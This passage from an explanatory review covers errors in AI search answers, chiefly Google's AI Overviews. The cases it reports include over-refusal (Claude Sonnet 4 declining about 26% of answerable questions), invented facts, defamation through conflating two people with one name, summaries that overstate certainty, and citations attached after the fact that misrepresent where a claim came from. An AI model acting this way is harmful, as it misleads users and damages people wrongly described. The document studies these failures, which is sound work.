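More recent models can be much better at declining to answer, but results depend heavily on how researchers ask. In *Biomedical Evidence Conflicts*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave eight models sets of two to four PubMed abstracts. In 481 cases, the abstracts did not answer the question. For example, one question was how sodium affects the hormone prolactin, but the abstracts were about how prolactin affects sodium. Models such as GPT-6.1 Terra and Gemini 3.6 Flash declined to answer more than 95% of these questions, while two versions of Gemma declined only 53% to 56%. The required answer format included a field for limitations, which may have encouraged caution.

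In *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, Mohammadi (2026) asked models three-part questions about subjects such as visas and university admission, and supplied text that often covered only some of the parts. Claude Haiku 4.5 made unsupported claims on 71% of the parts that the text did not cover, though some of those claims may have been true. When Mohammadi added one sentence telling it to answer only from the text and point out any gaps, the rate fell to zero. For the small model Llama 3.1 8B, it fell from 90% to 6%. The pilot had only 30 cases, but a change this large suggests that a search engine's hidden instructions could matter as much as its choice of model.

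Models can also be too cautious. In *LIT-RAGBench* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4 was good at declining to answer when the evidence was missing or contradictory, but it also declined about 26% of the questions it should have answered. Gemini 2.5 Pro declined under 5% of them.

### Questions that assume something false

Joren and colleagues left out the FreshQA questions that rest on a false assumption, but search users often ask such questions without knowing it. Someone who types "What does *Hylesia nigricans* eat in Mexico?" wrongly assumes that the moth lives there. The search then favors pages that mention Mexico, and an answer that names a plant confirms the mistake without stating it.

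The best-known examples involve made-up idioms. According to Tangermann in Futurism, the writer Meaghan Wilson-Anastasios noticed in April 2025 that AI Overviews would explain a made-up saying if the user added the word "meaning". AI Overviews explained "You can't lick a badger twice" as meaning that nobody can trick a person a second time. Engadget's *You can trick Google's AI Overviews into explaining made-up idioms* added several more, including "Rope won't pull a dead fish", which supposedly meant that force is not enough without cooperation.

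Adding "meaning" to a search for a phrase implies that the phrase has one. The explanations are reasonable interpretations of the words, so the false part is mainly the claim that people use the phrase. When the news outlet SAN searched for "milk the thunder meaning", the overview cited the nearest match that retrieval had found, a page about odd English phrases. *Users catch Google AI Overviews inventing fake facts* reports that the page explained "steal someone's thunder" and "crying over spilt milk" but did not mention "milk the thunder". When SAN repeated the search later, Google highlighted entirely different sources.

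Android Authority's *Hilarious gibberish or AI's fatal flaw?* (2025) notes that Google's results page reported no matches for the exact words of one invented saying, while the overview on the same page explained it. Google told the site that when people make nonsensical or "false premise" searches, its systems look for the most relevant results they can find, and that it sometimes shows overviews to provide helpful context. It described data voids as a challenge for all search engines and said it had made changes to show fewer overviews for them.

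Nobody seems to have published a systematic repeat of the idiom searches in 2026. In October, however, *Google AI Overviews For No Search Results & Typos* (Schwartz, 2026) reported that overviews still often appear when Google cannot match a query to any page. In some, Google now tells the user that the query looks like a typo or random typing. This is better than inventing a meaning, but gibberish is easier to recognize than a sensible question about a real moth in the wrong country.

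Overviews can also accept part of a false assumption. The Australian research center ADM+S tested searches based on conspiracy theories, and on one topic 12.5% of the overviews presented the false claims as one side of a legitimate debate. A biologist who asks about a "disputed" range that no specialist disputes could get a similar answer.

### Fiction in the form of a scientific record

AI Overviews have repeated satire and jokes since their launch. In May 2024, Willison's *Some goofy results from 'AI Overviews' in Google Search* pointed to examples from the satirical newspaper The Onion and from Reddit. Those sources read like jokes to most people. Stories from the SCP Foundation, a website where many authors write horror about an imaginary organization that captures strange creatures and objects, are harder to recognize as fiction because they are written as numbered files with test logs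 and containment procedures.

*Google's AI Overviews Feature Is Telling Users That SCP Horror Fiction Entities Are Real* (Harrison Dupré, June 2026) reported at least 20 searches for which an overview presented these stories as fact. The overview for SCP-565 described a human head that crawls across the seabed and behaves like a real species of coral crab, *Carpilius convexus*. It added that DNA and dental records had identified the dead man, and recommended the "official" document. Another search was for SCP-779, a wasp-like parasite whose venom makes people see it as a fairy. In the story of SCP-426, a toaster makes anyone who mentions it speak as if they were the toaster, and the overview began, "Hello, I am SCP-426".

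Several features of these stories probably mislead the system:

- The code "SCP-565" appears mostly on pages by fans, who have no reason to repeat that the story is fiction. The search therefore finds several pages that agree and few that correct them.
- The website has a prominent disclaimer, but the model works from short extracts, which may not include it.
- The stories use dates, measurements, species names and forensic evidence in a flat technical style. In most training text, that style goes with factual writing.
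- Google rewards the model for statements that the retrieved pages support, and the pages do support these.

The model almost certainly learned in training that the SCP Foundation is fiction. But supplied text can override what a model learned in training, as Joachimiak and colleagues found when they swapped gene descriptions. A check for sufficient context would not help, because the story answers the question completely. Besides finding a matching sentence, the system would need to judge what kind of document it has.

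Harrison Dupré does not give the total number of searches, so we can't calculate an error rate from the 20 cases. Most people who search for these codes are probably fans who want a summary of the story. Some overviews also used words such as "lore", which hint that the material is fiction. The Next Web's *Google's AI is confidently telling people that horror fan-fiction monsters are real* (2026) reports that when Digital Trends repeated the searches, some overviews called the entities fictional. Google may have fixed part of the problem, or the answers may vary from one search to the next.

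The same thing has happened with invented biology outside the SCP stories. *Google's AI Is Destroying Search, the Internet, and Your Brain* quotes a horror artist, Valdés-Hevia, who posted about a "Parasitic Encephalization Theory", in which the nervous system is a parasite that took over an early ancestor of the vertebrates. A reader searched for the term and got an overview that presented it as a real theory. Because the artist had made up the term, the web must have held little about it apart from the post, so the error came from both the data void and the fiction.

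A medical experiment deliberately exploited this weakness. Smithsonian Magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether AI Knew It Was Fake* describes how Almira Osmanovic Thunström of the University of Gothenburg and her team made up "bixonimania", an eye condition supposedly associated with computer screens, and wrote about it in fake preprints (articles posted before peer review). ChatGPT and other chatbots then suggested it to people who described sore eyes. According to *'Bixonimania' Is a Fake Disease*, an article on Nurse.org, three researchers in India cited the preprints as real in a peer-reviewed journal, which later retracted their paper. Until the retraction, a search engine could have found a journal article that appeared to confirm the disease.

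### Pages written by AI

Errors could circulate in a similar way when the retrieved page is itself the work of a language model. For a little-known moth, the steps might be:

1. A model guesses the moth's food plant.
2. A website that publishes AI-written species profiles posts the guess.
3. A search engine retrieves the profile, because few other pages mention the moth.
4. The search engine's answer repeats the guess with a link, and another website copies the answer.
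5. Developers include both pages in the training text of a later model.

Two web pages now agree, although both come from one guess. To a system that looks for corroboration, the claim seems better supported than a correct food plant record that appears in only one old article.

Allaham and Diakopoulos measured how often search engines cite such pages. The four systems they tested cited 26,266 different sources, and the researchers could extract text from 19,154 of them. Pangram, a program that estimates whether AI wrote a text, flagged 3,056 of these, or about 16%. The share was 27.8% for Copilot, 14.7% for Gemini, 9.4% for Perplexity and 7.3% for ChatGPT. Twenty-eight of the flagged pages were another AI system's answers, from a site that calls itself an "AI-powered research tool" and says on its homepage that "accuracy is hard".

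The detector made no mistakes on 200 texts by people and 200 by recent models. Its true rate of false alarms is therefore probably below about 1.5%, which would account for fewer than 300 of the flagged pages. But it missed about 31% of 105 articles from seven websites that journalists had identified as publishing AI-written text. If it missed the same share of AI-written pages among the cited sources, about 23% of those sources would be AI-written instead of 16%.

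This calculation assumes that AI wrote all 105 articles, which Allaham and Diakopoulos could not confirm. The human-written texts dated from before 2022 and came from only four kinds of source, so the detector may wrongly flag more recent pages of other kinds. It flagged some articles in PubMed Central, a US government archive of biomedical papers. Many of their authors may have done the research themselves and used AI to improve the English. Allaham and Diakopoulos did not check whether the flagged pages were accurate, so their figures do not show how many errors are in circulation.

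They also did not study questions about particular species. Environmental questions, the closest group, led to the most flagged pages, but health questions had the highest share, with 16.3% of their cited sources flagged compared with 13.3% for the environment. The share could well be higher for specialist questions. The 25 most cited websites accounted for only 2.9% of the flagged pages, and the rest came from a very large number of less-cited sites. For a question about a common disease, a search engine can draw on government pages and major journals, but for a moth with few pages of any kind, an AI-written profile may be the only one that appears to answer the question.

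## How the written answer departs from the pages it was given

An answer can be false even if the search finds accurate pages that contain everything the user asked for. The model selects facts from the pages, rewords them and fits them into a few sentences. In doing so, it can attach a fact to the wrong species, leave out the conditions under which a finding holds, or add a detail that none of the pages mention. The system may then link the answer to a page the model didn't use in writing it.

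### Two subjects with one name

In December 2025, the Canadian fiddler Ashley MacIsaac lost a concert booking because a Google AI Overview falsely stated that he had been convicted of sexual assault and other crimes and was on the national sex offender registry. According to the Lethbridge Herald (2025), the false claims came from articles about another man in Atlantic Canada with the same last name. MacIsaac says Google apologized. *Canadian Musician Sues Google Over AI-Generated Defamation* (2026), an entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, records the lawsuit that followed.

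The articles about the other man may well have been accurate. Forrester (2026), in *Accurate Facts Can Still Produce A False AI Answer*, calls this kind of error entity conflation. Lee, Ye and Choi (2024), in *AmbigDocs*, built a test for it from Wikipedia's disambiguation pages, which list different subjects with the same name. For example, a model might be given documents about several people named Michael Jordan and asked where Michael Jordan studied. A good answer would say which Jordan studied where. The leading models of the time often left this unclear or treated the different people as one.

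Such errors can pass a check that examines each claim separately. If a paragraph credits one "Michael Jordan" with both the basketball player's championships and the computer scientist's university post, each claim is true of someone with that name. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (Chiang, 2024) found that two common measures, one based on atomic claims and one on citations, overestimate the accuracy of such paragraphs. Four freely available models scored more than 10% lower on a revised measure that accounts for shared names.

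In biology, different organisms can share a name. Zoologists and botanists follow separate naming codes, so *Oenanthe* is both a genus of small birds, the wheatears, and a genus of plants, the water dropworts, some of which are deadly. Authors also shorten the genus to an initial after its first mention. *E. coli* usually means the bacterium *Escherichia coli*, but in a paper about gut parasites it can mean the amoeba *Entamoeba coli*. An extract from the middle of such a paper may not include the full name.

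A model can also combine true statements into a false one even when only one species is involved. Suppose one page says that a moth species in central Brazil lays its eggs when the rainy season starts, and another says that the rainy season in Costa Rica starts in May. The model may write that the moth lays its eggs in May, which is wrong for the moths in central Brazil, where the rains start around October.

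### Findings that lose their limits

Scientific papers usually report what happened to a particular sample under particular conditions, and a short summary has little room for those details. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, tested how often language models leave them out. They collected 4,900 summaries from ten models, including versions of ChatGPT, Claude, Llama and DeepSeek. Of these, 4,300 were summaries of 200 abstracts from leading journals in science and medicine, and 600 were summaries of full medical articles. They counted a conclusion as generalized if it met any of three conditions:

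- It applied to a whole category, without a number or a word such as "many". In one trial, a weekly dose of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama 3.3 called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for them.
- It was in the present tense. One study found that caffeinated coffee "did not result in significantly more" premature heartbeats of a certain kind. ChatGPT-3.5 wrote that it "does not significantly increase" them.
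- It recommended an action. One abstract mentioned implications for government communicators, and Claude 2 wrote that they "should consider" more formal designs.

Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 already had a generalized conclusion. The table shows how many of the 100 summaries had one, first with a simple request and then with a prompt that also told the model not to introduce inaccuracies.

| Model | Simple request | Told to avoid inaccuracies |
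|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 46 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 56 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |

Asking for accuracy made generalized conclusions more likely from every model in the table except Claude, and roughly doubled their odds overall. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest, but did not test, that mentioning inaccuracies may make them more likely, much as people who try not to think of a pink elephant tend to think of one.

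Peters and Chin-Yee compared the models with human writers on 100 medical articles that experts had summarized for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a publication for doctors. The experts' summaries did not differ significantly from the articles in how often they contained generalized conclusions. The odds of such a conclusion were 4.85 times as high in summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek as in the experts' summaries. Peters and Chin-Yee describe this as "nearly five times more likely", but odds are the share of texts with such a conclusion divided by the share without one. If 30% of the experts' summaries had such a conclusion, for instance, about 68% of the models' summaries would, a little more than twice as many. They also point out that other human writers, such as university press offices, may exaggerate more than these experts do.

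"Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research" recommends Claude for summarizing science because its summaries did not differ significantly from the originals. This is weak evidence for Claude, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet generalized in 40 of its 100 summaries and ChatGPT-4.5, whose summaries did differ significantly from the originals, generalized in 41.

The study also measures wording, and a change in wording does not always make a statement false. Peters and Chin-Yee did not judge whether the evidence justified the broader claims. The present tense is normal when describing a moth's wing pattern, which does not depend on one sample. The dulaglutide summary is a clearer error, because the conclusion it summarized did not mention the drug's safety.

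### Newer models and certainty

Nobody seems to have repeated this test with models released in 2026. The closest study is *From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which had models reword sentences from scientific papers and radiology reports, then had GPT-5.4 mini judge which version sounded more certain. The judge was not told which version was the original, and its verdicts matched average human opinion better than a typical person's did.

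Most of the five models in the main experiment made scientific findings sound more certain 1.5 to 2 times as often as they made them sound less certain. The results for larger models were more mixed. When Gemini 3.5 Flash rewrote findings as news, it made 50% sound more certain and 20% less certain. For Claude Opus 4.7, the figures were 32% and 24%. Not all models tend to exaggerate, since GPT-5.4 made only 15% sound more certain and 31% less certain.

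In another experiment, closer to what a search engine does, the five models summarized 500 abstracts and changed the certainty of 15% to 25% of the claims. They raised certainty 3 to 11 times as often as they lowered it, but Belem and colleagues had not checked their judge against human opinion for this task.

They also found that telling the models to keep the meaning, not to hallucinate and to preserve the original certainty reduced the share of altered news sentences from 64% to 42%. Only the instruction about certainty stopped the models from raising certainty more often than they lowered it, so a specific instruction may work better than a general request for accuracy. Reducing the models' randomness is a less dependable remedy. Peters and Chin-Yee found 76% lower odds of a generalized conclusion when they set it to zero, but the same setting led to more changes in certainty in Belem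 and colleagues' tests.

In a follow-up, *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) suggest one reason models drop qualifications. They showed research conclusions to 432 people, ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1. On a five-point scale, ChatGPT-5 rated unqualified conclusions about one point more credible than laypeople did, whereas psychologists and biomedical researchers rated them slightly less credible. When asked how best to report a finding, 64% of people chose "this study suggests" and 6% chose the plain claim. ChatGPT-5 chose the plain claim 52% of the time. The study did not examine summaries written by the models, so the connection is plausible but untested.

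Some of the exaggeration is already in the source. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (Thelwall, 2026) used an OpenAI model to rate how strongly articles in eight journals stated their main result. In six of the journals, including ones in agronomy and chemistry, the claim was stronger in the abstract than in the discussion. The study used only one model and journals from one publisher. Still, if a search engine can read only the abstract, even a faithful summary may overstate what the paper found.

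### Two abstracts and a false summary

The following abstracts are about two invented moths of the same invented genus.

> We raised 40 caterpillars of *Lumettia fusca* from a single valley in Peru. They fed on guava leaves in the laboratory, but we never found them on guava in the wild. Their hairs caused no reaction in four volunteers.

> *Lumettia alba* is common in coffee plantations from Colombia to Bolivia. In wet years, its caterpillars strip the coffee bushes. Workers who touched the hairs had severe rashes, possibly caused by a venom. We found no *L. fusca* in any plantation.

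A user asks where *Lumettia fusca* lives, what it eats and whether it stings. The model receives both abstracts and writes:

> *Lumettia fusca* is common in coffee plantations from Colombia to Bolivia (a). Its caterpillars feed on guava leaves (b) and strip the coffee bushes (c). People who touch the hairs get severe rashes caused by a venom (d).

| Phrase | Where it comes from | Error |
|---|---|---|
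| (a) common in coffee plantations from Colombia to Bolivia | Second abstract | This is true of *L. alba*. The researchers found no *L. fusca* in the plantations. |
| (b) feed on guava leaves | First abstract | The caterpillars did this only in the laboratory. |
| (c) strip the coffee bushes | Second abstract | This is true of *L. alba*, and only in wet years. |
| (d) severe rashes caused by a venom | Second abstract | This is about *L. alba*, and "possibly" is missing. The hairs of *L. fusca* caused no reaction in the volunteers. |

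A reader who searches the second abstract for "coffee plantations" will find the exact phrase. An automated check that splits the summary into claims could also accept (c) if it doesn't replace "its" in "its caterpillars" with the species name.

The summary omits the two sentences, about the plantations and the volunteers, that would have prevented the worst errors. Spitale and Germani (2026), in *The 42 problem in AI-assisted research*, argue that how much a summary leaves out matters less than whether readers can recover it. With links to both abstracts, a careful reader could recover the missing sentences, but nothing in the summary suggests a reason to look.

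### Details that none of the pages contain

Every phrase in the moth example has a source, but in other cases the model adds a detail that the pages lack, either from its training or as a guess. Williams (2026), in *Faithful by Design*, had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash summarize 200 clinical trials for three audiences, producing 1,800 summaries. Unsupported claims were the main problem with all three models. Retrieval from a database of medical literature brought a statistically significant but very small improvement.

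An invented detail can make a summary look more careful than it is. In *AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper*, Illingworth (2026) describes asking Claude to summarize a paper about poetry workshops on environmental change. Claude replied that the paper proved that poetry boosts memory by 27%. The study did not examine memory or contain that figure. The error would be easier to understand if Claude had been given only the title, but a reader can't tell from the summary what it was given.

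The novelist Chuck Wendig has no cat, but in December 2025 an AI Overview described one named Boomba and cited a site called Wengie Wiki. Wengie is a YouTuber, so the error may have started with the similar names. Further overviews contained claims that Boomba had died and that Wendig had adopted another cat, Franken. They cited Wendig's blog, terribleminds, where neither name had ever appeared, according to PC Gamer's *Google's AI overview search results are so dumb*. The system may have linked to the blog because it is an obvious match for almost any question about Wendig. More searches returned claims that Wendig had other pets, had cancer and had publicly embraced Christianity.

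Wendig wrote a post about these answers and ended it with a joke about a "definitely real" cat named Sir Mewlington Von Pissbreath, who wears a top hat and speaks limited Cantonese. Six weeks later, AI Overviews repeated the joke as fact. The link was accurate because the blog now contained the claim, but the claim was false. The post also mentioned the names Boomba and Franken, so someone who checked the earlier citation after the post appeared could have found them on the blog.

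In a February 2026 follow-up on terribleminds, *vital cat update an update to the update*, Wendig complained that the overview now called the cat a joke. In the comments, he suggested PC Gamer's article as the likely cause. The next day, a reader asked Google whether Wendig was allergic to cats, and the answer again treated the cat as real, citing a February blog post as confirmation. Wendig was trying to be funny and presumably picked the strangest answers, so the case doesn't show how often this happens.

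### Links attached after the claim

A link can also support a claim that the model did not take from the linked page. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) calls a citation correct if the cited document supports the statement, and faithful if the model was also given that document and it influenced what the model wrote. For example, a model may know from training that Berlin is the capital of Germany, write this and then cite a retrieved page that agrees. That citation is correct but unfaithful, and the paper calls the process post-rationalization. If the model instead cites a page that mentions only Berlin's nightlife, the citation is neither correct nor faithful.

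AI search systems add citations at different stages. Some write the answer first and then search for sources to support it. Others retrieve documents before writing but add the citations afterward. Wallat and colleagues consider both methods unfaithful by design, because the citations do not reflect how the model produced the answer. AI Overviews seem to work similarly, since Google describes adding the links after the answer is written. In a third kind of system, the model writes the citations along with the answer, so they could reflect what it used.

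Wallat and colleagues tested a system of this third kind, Command R+ from the company Cohere, on questions that people had asked and that Wikipedia could answer:

1. The model received five Wikipedia passages and wrote an answer with citations.
2. The researchers took a short phrase that had a citation, such as "Emperor penguin", and added it to the end of a different passage.
3. The model answered the same question again, this time with the altered passage among its documents.
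4. Where the phrase appeared in the new answer, the researchers checked whether the model now cited the altered passage for it.

The added phrase supports nothing by itself, so the model should have ignored it. But it cited the altered passage in 12% of cases when the passage was random, 57% when it was relevant but previously uncited, and 55% when the model had already cited it for something else. The model apparently chose many of its citations by matching words, at least among passages on the right topic.

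Wallat and colleagues summarize this by saying that up to 57% of citations are unfaithful, which is a broader claim than their experiment supports. The 57% is the share of planted passages that the model cited, and ordinary search results do not contain planted passages. The model may also have taken its answer from a genuine passage and then added a citation to the altered one. They tested one model on one set of questions and acknowledge that other models and data need testing.

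A more direct test would be to change the fact in the cited passage and check whether the answer changes. Wallat and colleagues list such a change in the answer as a condition for a faithful citation, but they did not test it.

A correct citation helps a reader check a claim, however the system chose it. But a system that looks for sources after writing an answer will tend to pick pages that agree with it. Suppose a search returns five pages about a moth. Four list its food plant as unknown, and the fifth lists oak without giving evidence. If the model writes "oak" from its training, the system will probably cite the fifth page. The reader then sees a source that confirms the claim and may never learn about the other four.

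## How often cited pages fail to support the answer

Outside researchers can check whether the linked pages support an answer, though they cannot observe how the search engine picks its links. Published failure rates range from about 5% of claims to more than 90% of statements. The rates vary partly because the systems differ, but also because researchers have counted different things, read different amounts of the cited pages and asked very different questions.

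### Citation recall and precision

Most audits use some version of two measures from Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*:

citation recall = sentences that their citations fully support / all sentences that state a fact

citation precision = citations that support their sentence / all citations

Recall falls when a system makes statements without supporting them, and precision falls when it adds citations that don't help support its statements. A system that cited every page on the web after each sentence would have high recall but very low precision.

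Some citations support only part of a sentence. Liu and colleagues count such a citation as correct if the cited pages together support the whole sentence but no single page does. The table applies this rule to a four-sentence answer about an invented moth that cites four invented pages, A to D.

| Sentence | Citations | Relevant content of the pages | Full support? | Correct citations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
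| Its caterpillars eat guava leaves. | A | A: guava leaves | Yes | 1 |
| It lives in Peru and Bolivia. | B, C | B: Peru; C: Bolivia | Yes | 2 |
| It is common and flies at night. | A, D | A: flies at night; D: nothing | No | 0 |
| Its hairs do not irritate human skin. | None | None | No | 0 |

Two of the four sentences have full support, so recall is 50%. Three of the five citations are correct, so precision is 60%. Removing both links from the third sentence would raise precision to 100% but leave recall at 50%. Neither number measures whether the sentences are true, and the moth's hairs may well be harmless.

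Liu and colleagues put 1,450 queries to each of four search engines in February and March 2023 and had 34 people check the answers.

| Search engine | Citation recall | Citation precision |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 68.7% | 72.7% |
| NeevaAI | 67.6% | 72.0% |
| Bing Chat | 58.7% | 89.5% |
| YouChat | 11.1% | 63.6% |
| Average | 51.5% | 74.5% |

These results are dated because developers have since replaced the underlying models several times, but the differences between types of question may still be informative. Average recall was 63.4% for questions with a short answer on Wikipedia, 53.4% for those with no answer there, and 44.3% for essay questions from an Oxford entrance exam, which few web pages address directly. Liu and colleagues suggest that systems make more unsupported statements when the search finds nothing that answers the question. Searches about obscure species often fail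 in this way.

### Google's AI Overviews in spring 2026

Xu and colleagues presented the largest audit of AI Overviews in October 2026. Their 55,393 trending queries produced 7,583 overviews. Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning could extract and check atomic claims in 7,491 of these overviews, for a total of 98,020 claims.

| Label | Claims | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Clear: a page contains the claim outright | 82,933 | 84.6% |
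| Vague: a page supports it in broader terms | 4,271 | 4.4% |
| Omitted: no page deals with the matter | 6,840 | 7.0% |
| Incorrect: a page contradicts it | 2,609 | 2.7% |
| Ambiguous: the pages conflict | 1,367 | 1.4% |

The last three labels add up to the 11.0% of claims that Xu and colleagues consider unsupported. It would be wrong to conclude that the failure rate has dropped from 48.5% in 2023 to 11% now, because the newer test is easier to pass in two ways:

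- A claim passes if any page cited in the overview supports it, even if the link next to it does not. This matters, because *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) found that a substantial fraction of chatbots' claims had their support in a link elsewhere in the same answer.
- The units are smaller. If a sentence contains three facts and each independently has an 89% chance of support, all three have support only about 70% of the time.

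Two people checked samples of the model's work. In 100 overviews, the model had extracted 1,379 claims, of which only 24 were faulty. But it had missed 273 facts, so about a sixth of the facts went unchecked. The same people then judged 100 claims themselves, 20 for each label, and agreed with the model on 98. They confirmed all 60 failures, so the model probably labels few claims as failures by mistake.

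The model made both of its mistakes by overrating how well the cited page supported the claim, and one was among the 20 claims labeled "clear". One mistake in 20 is compatible with a true error rate from almost zero to about 25%. Since 85% of all claims have this label, the model may have counted a fair number of unsupported claims as supported.

The method also makes the overviews look worse than they are, because Xu and colleagues did not read pages on Facebook, YouTube, Reddit and similar sites, which make up about 14% of the citations. Of the 9,449 claims labeled "omitted" or "incorrect", 5,658 came from overviews that cited at least one such page. If the unread pages supported all 5,658 claims, the overall failure rate would fall to about 5.3%.

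That figure is probably too low, even as a lower limit. A claim that one cited page contradicts and another supports belongs under "ambiguous", which still counts as a failure. Support from an unread Facebook page could therefore stop an omitted claim from counting as a failure, but not an incorrect one. If the unread pages supported only the omitted claims, the rate would be about 6.7%.

Live data caused false alarms too. Only 48.2% of claims in the climate category passed, mainly because many of these queries asked for a weather forecast. Google took the temperatures from a live feed, and the numbers on the cited pages had changed by the time the researchers' program saved them. Announcements of school closings caused the same problem. The effect on the total is small, however: if the 128 climate overviews were of average length, their failures account for less than one of the 11 percentage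 points.

For trending queries, the share of unsupported claims is probably between 5% and 11%, or a little higher if the model often counted unsupported claims as supported. The share varied by topic, with 94.8% of health claims and 91.8% of science claims consistent with the cited pages. Xu and colleagues found that whether a page supported a claim had little to do with the quality of the source, so citing more reputable websites would not by itself solve the problem.

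An audit also checks only one version of each answer. When the same query produced an overview on two different days, the wording was identical in only 0.06% of cases and the set of links in 0.24%. Some of this is because trending topics change quickly. But when Grossman, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran the same query twice for *How Generative AI Disrupts Search*, they also found that overviews were less consistent than ordinary search results. This makes the forum user's report of a moth answer that kept switching between yes and no more plausible.

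### Whether the failures cluster

The average overview in the audit made about 13 claims. If each claim had an 11% chance of failing, independently of the others, the share of 13-claim overviews with no failures would be

(1 − 0.11)^13 ≈ 0.22

or 22%. In fact, 3,141 of the 7,491 overviews, or 41.9%, had none. The 10,816 unsupported claims were all in the other 4,350 overviews, about 2.5 in each.

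Differences in length explain part of the gap between 22% and 41.9%. The overviews contained up to 64 claims, and short ones are more likely to have no failures. For example, if half of them contained 5 claims and half contained 21, the average would still be 13, but 32% of the overviews would have no failures, assuming failures are independent.

Length explains the worst overviews much less well. In 205 overviews, the cited pages supported fewer than half of the claims. If every overview had made 13 claims and the failures were independent, only one or two overviews would have done this badly. Very short overviews would add some more, but hardly 200.

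Some of the clustering comes from the method. A weather overview with ten outdated numbers counts as ten failures, and an overview that relied on an unread Facebook page may fail on every claim it took from that page. But real failures should cluster too. If a search finds no page on a moth's life cycle, the answer may lack support for the food plant, the cocoon and the flight season. A reader who finds one unsupported claim therefore has some reason to distrust the rest of the answer. The 11% average may also be far too low for subjects that few pages cover.

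### Oumi's test of accuracy and support

Xu and colleagues did not check whether the claims were true. The AI startup Oumi, at the request of The New York Times, checked both whether the answers in Google's AI Overviews were true and whether the cited pages supported them. It ran 4,326 Google searches in October 2025 and repeated them in February 2026, after Google had upgraded AI Overviews from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3. The questions came from SimpleQA, an OpenAI test with short, exact answers.

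Oumi's program saved each AI Overview and the passages it cited. Many of the links lead to a particular fragment of a page, and the program extracted only that fragment. Oumi then used GPT-5 to judge whether the overview answered the question correctly, and its own model, HallOumi++, to judge whether the fragments supported each claim.

The figures in the first two rows below come from the newspaper's article, also published as *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?* in the Miami Herald. The October figure in the last row follows from the two above it.

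| | October 2025 (Gemini 2) | February 2026 (Gemini 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 85% | 91% |
| Correct answers that lacked full support | 37% | 56% |
| Answers both correct and fully supported | about 54% | 39% |

So Google's answers became more accurate but harder to verify. In February, the cited fragments supported 67% of individual claims. Oumi calls an overview trustworthy if it is both correct and fully supported. This implies that 61% of overviews were not trustworthy, although the headline of Oumi's post gives the figure as 50%.

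The 91% accuracy figure measures only whether an overview answered the question correctly, not whether its other statements were true. An overview that gave the right year for a scientist's birth but added a false birthplace would count as correct.

Google's AI Overviews can link to a relevant page and still give a wrong answer. One overview said that Bob Marley's home became a museum in 1987, but it opened in 1986. Of the three pages it cited, his daughter's Facebook page didn't give the opening date, a travel blog was inexact, and a Wikipedia article gave both years. Another overview linked to the Classical Music Hall of Fame's website, which lists the cellist Yo-Yo Ma, but said there was no record of his induction. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* describes a third case, in which Google found a suitable tourism website but named the wrong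 river to the west of Goldsboro, North Carolina.

### Google's objections

Google told the newspaper that the study had "serious holes". In its fuller statement, which appears in The Deep View's *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem* (2026), Google objected that the study used one AI model to grade another, that SimpleQA is old and full of errors, and that its questions don't reflect what people search for.

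Oumi replied that using AI judges is standard practice, including at Google, and that it had checked samples by hand to estimate the judges' error rates. In 25 accurate overviews, it found that HallOumi made no false positive judgments and about 3% false negative ones. This is reassuring, but the sample is small and provides little evidence of how HallOumi handles inaccurate overviews.

SimpleQA contains errors, but probably too few to matter much. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that about 3% of its answers are wrong. If Google's answer was right every time SimpleQA was wrong, the true accuracy would be about 94% instead of 91%. Google prefers a smaller version of the test with verified answers, but Oumi points out that Gemini models' scores on the two versions are within about 3 percentage points of each other. SimpleQA's errors also don't affect the 67%,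 because HallOumi++ compared the claims with the cited fragments, not with SimpleQA's answers.

Google's objection to the choice of questions is stronger. The Decoder notes that OpenAI built SimpleQA from questions that at least one AI model had got wrong, so they are harder than ordinary searches. It also points out that the study did not test whether people would have found better answers in the ordinary search results. For specialist science, however, SimpleQA may be more relevant than a sample of ordinary searches, because a question about an obscure moth is more like a hard factual question than a search for last night's score.

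The unusual questions do weaken the article's most alarming number, tens of millions of wrong answers every hour. Google handles more than 5 trillion searches a year, or about 570 million an hour, and 9% of that is about 51 million. But this assumes that every search produces an overview and is as hard as a SimpleQA question. Grossman and colleagues got overviews for 51.5% of a representative sample of real queries, which would reduce the number to about 26 million. Xu and colleagues got them for 13.7% of trending queries, which would reduce it to about 7 million. Both estimates would still be too high if ordinary questions are easier.

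### Why 11% and 33% can both be right

Oumi found that 33% of claims lacked support, three times the share that Xu and colleagues found. Both teams tested AI Overviews in early 2026, but their tests differed in almost every other way.

| | Xu and colleagues | Oumi |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | Trending searches, about half on sports | Difficult factual questions |
| Text compared with the claims | All readable text on the cited pages | Only the cited fragments, with page titles and addresses |
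| Overviews included | Those with at least one readable page | Those for which the program could find every cited fragment |
| Judge | Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning | HallOumi++ |
| Unsupported claims | 11% | 33% |

The amount of text checked could explain much of the gap. For example, a page might open by saying that a study took place in southern Brazil, then report three paragraphs later that the adult moths fly from November to February. If an overview says the moths fly in southern Brazil during those months and links to the later sentence, the full page supports the whole claim, but the linked sentence doesn't support the location.

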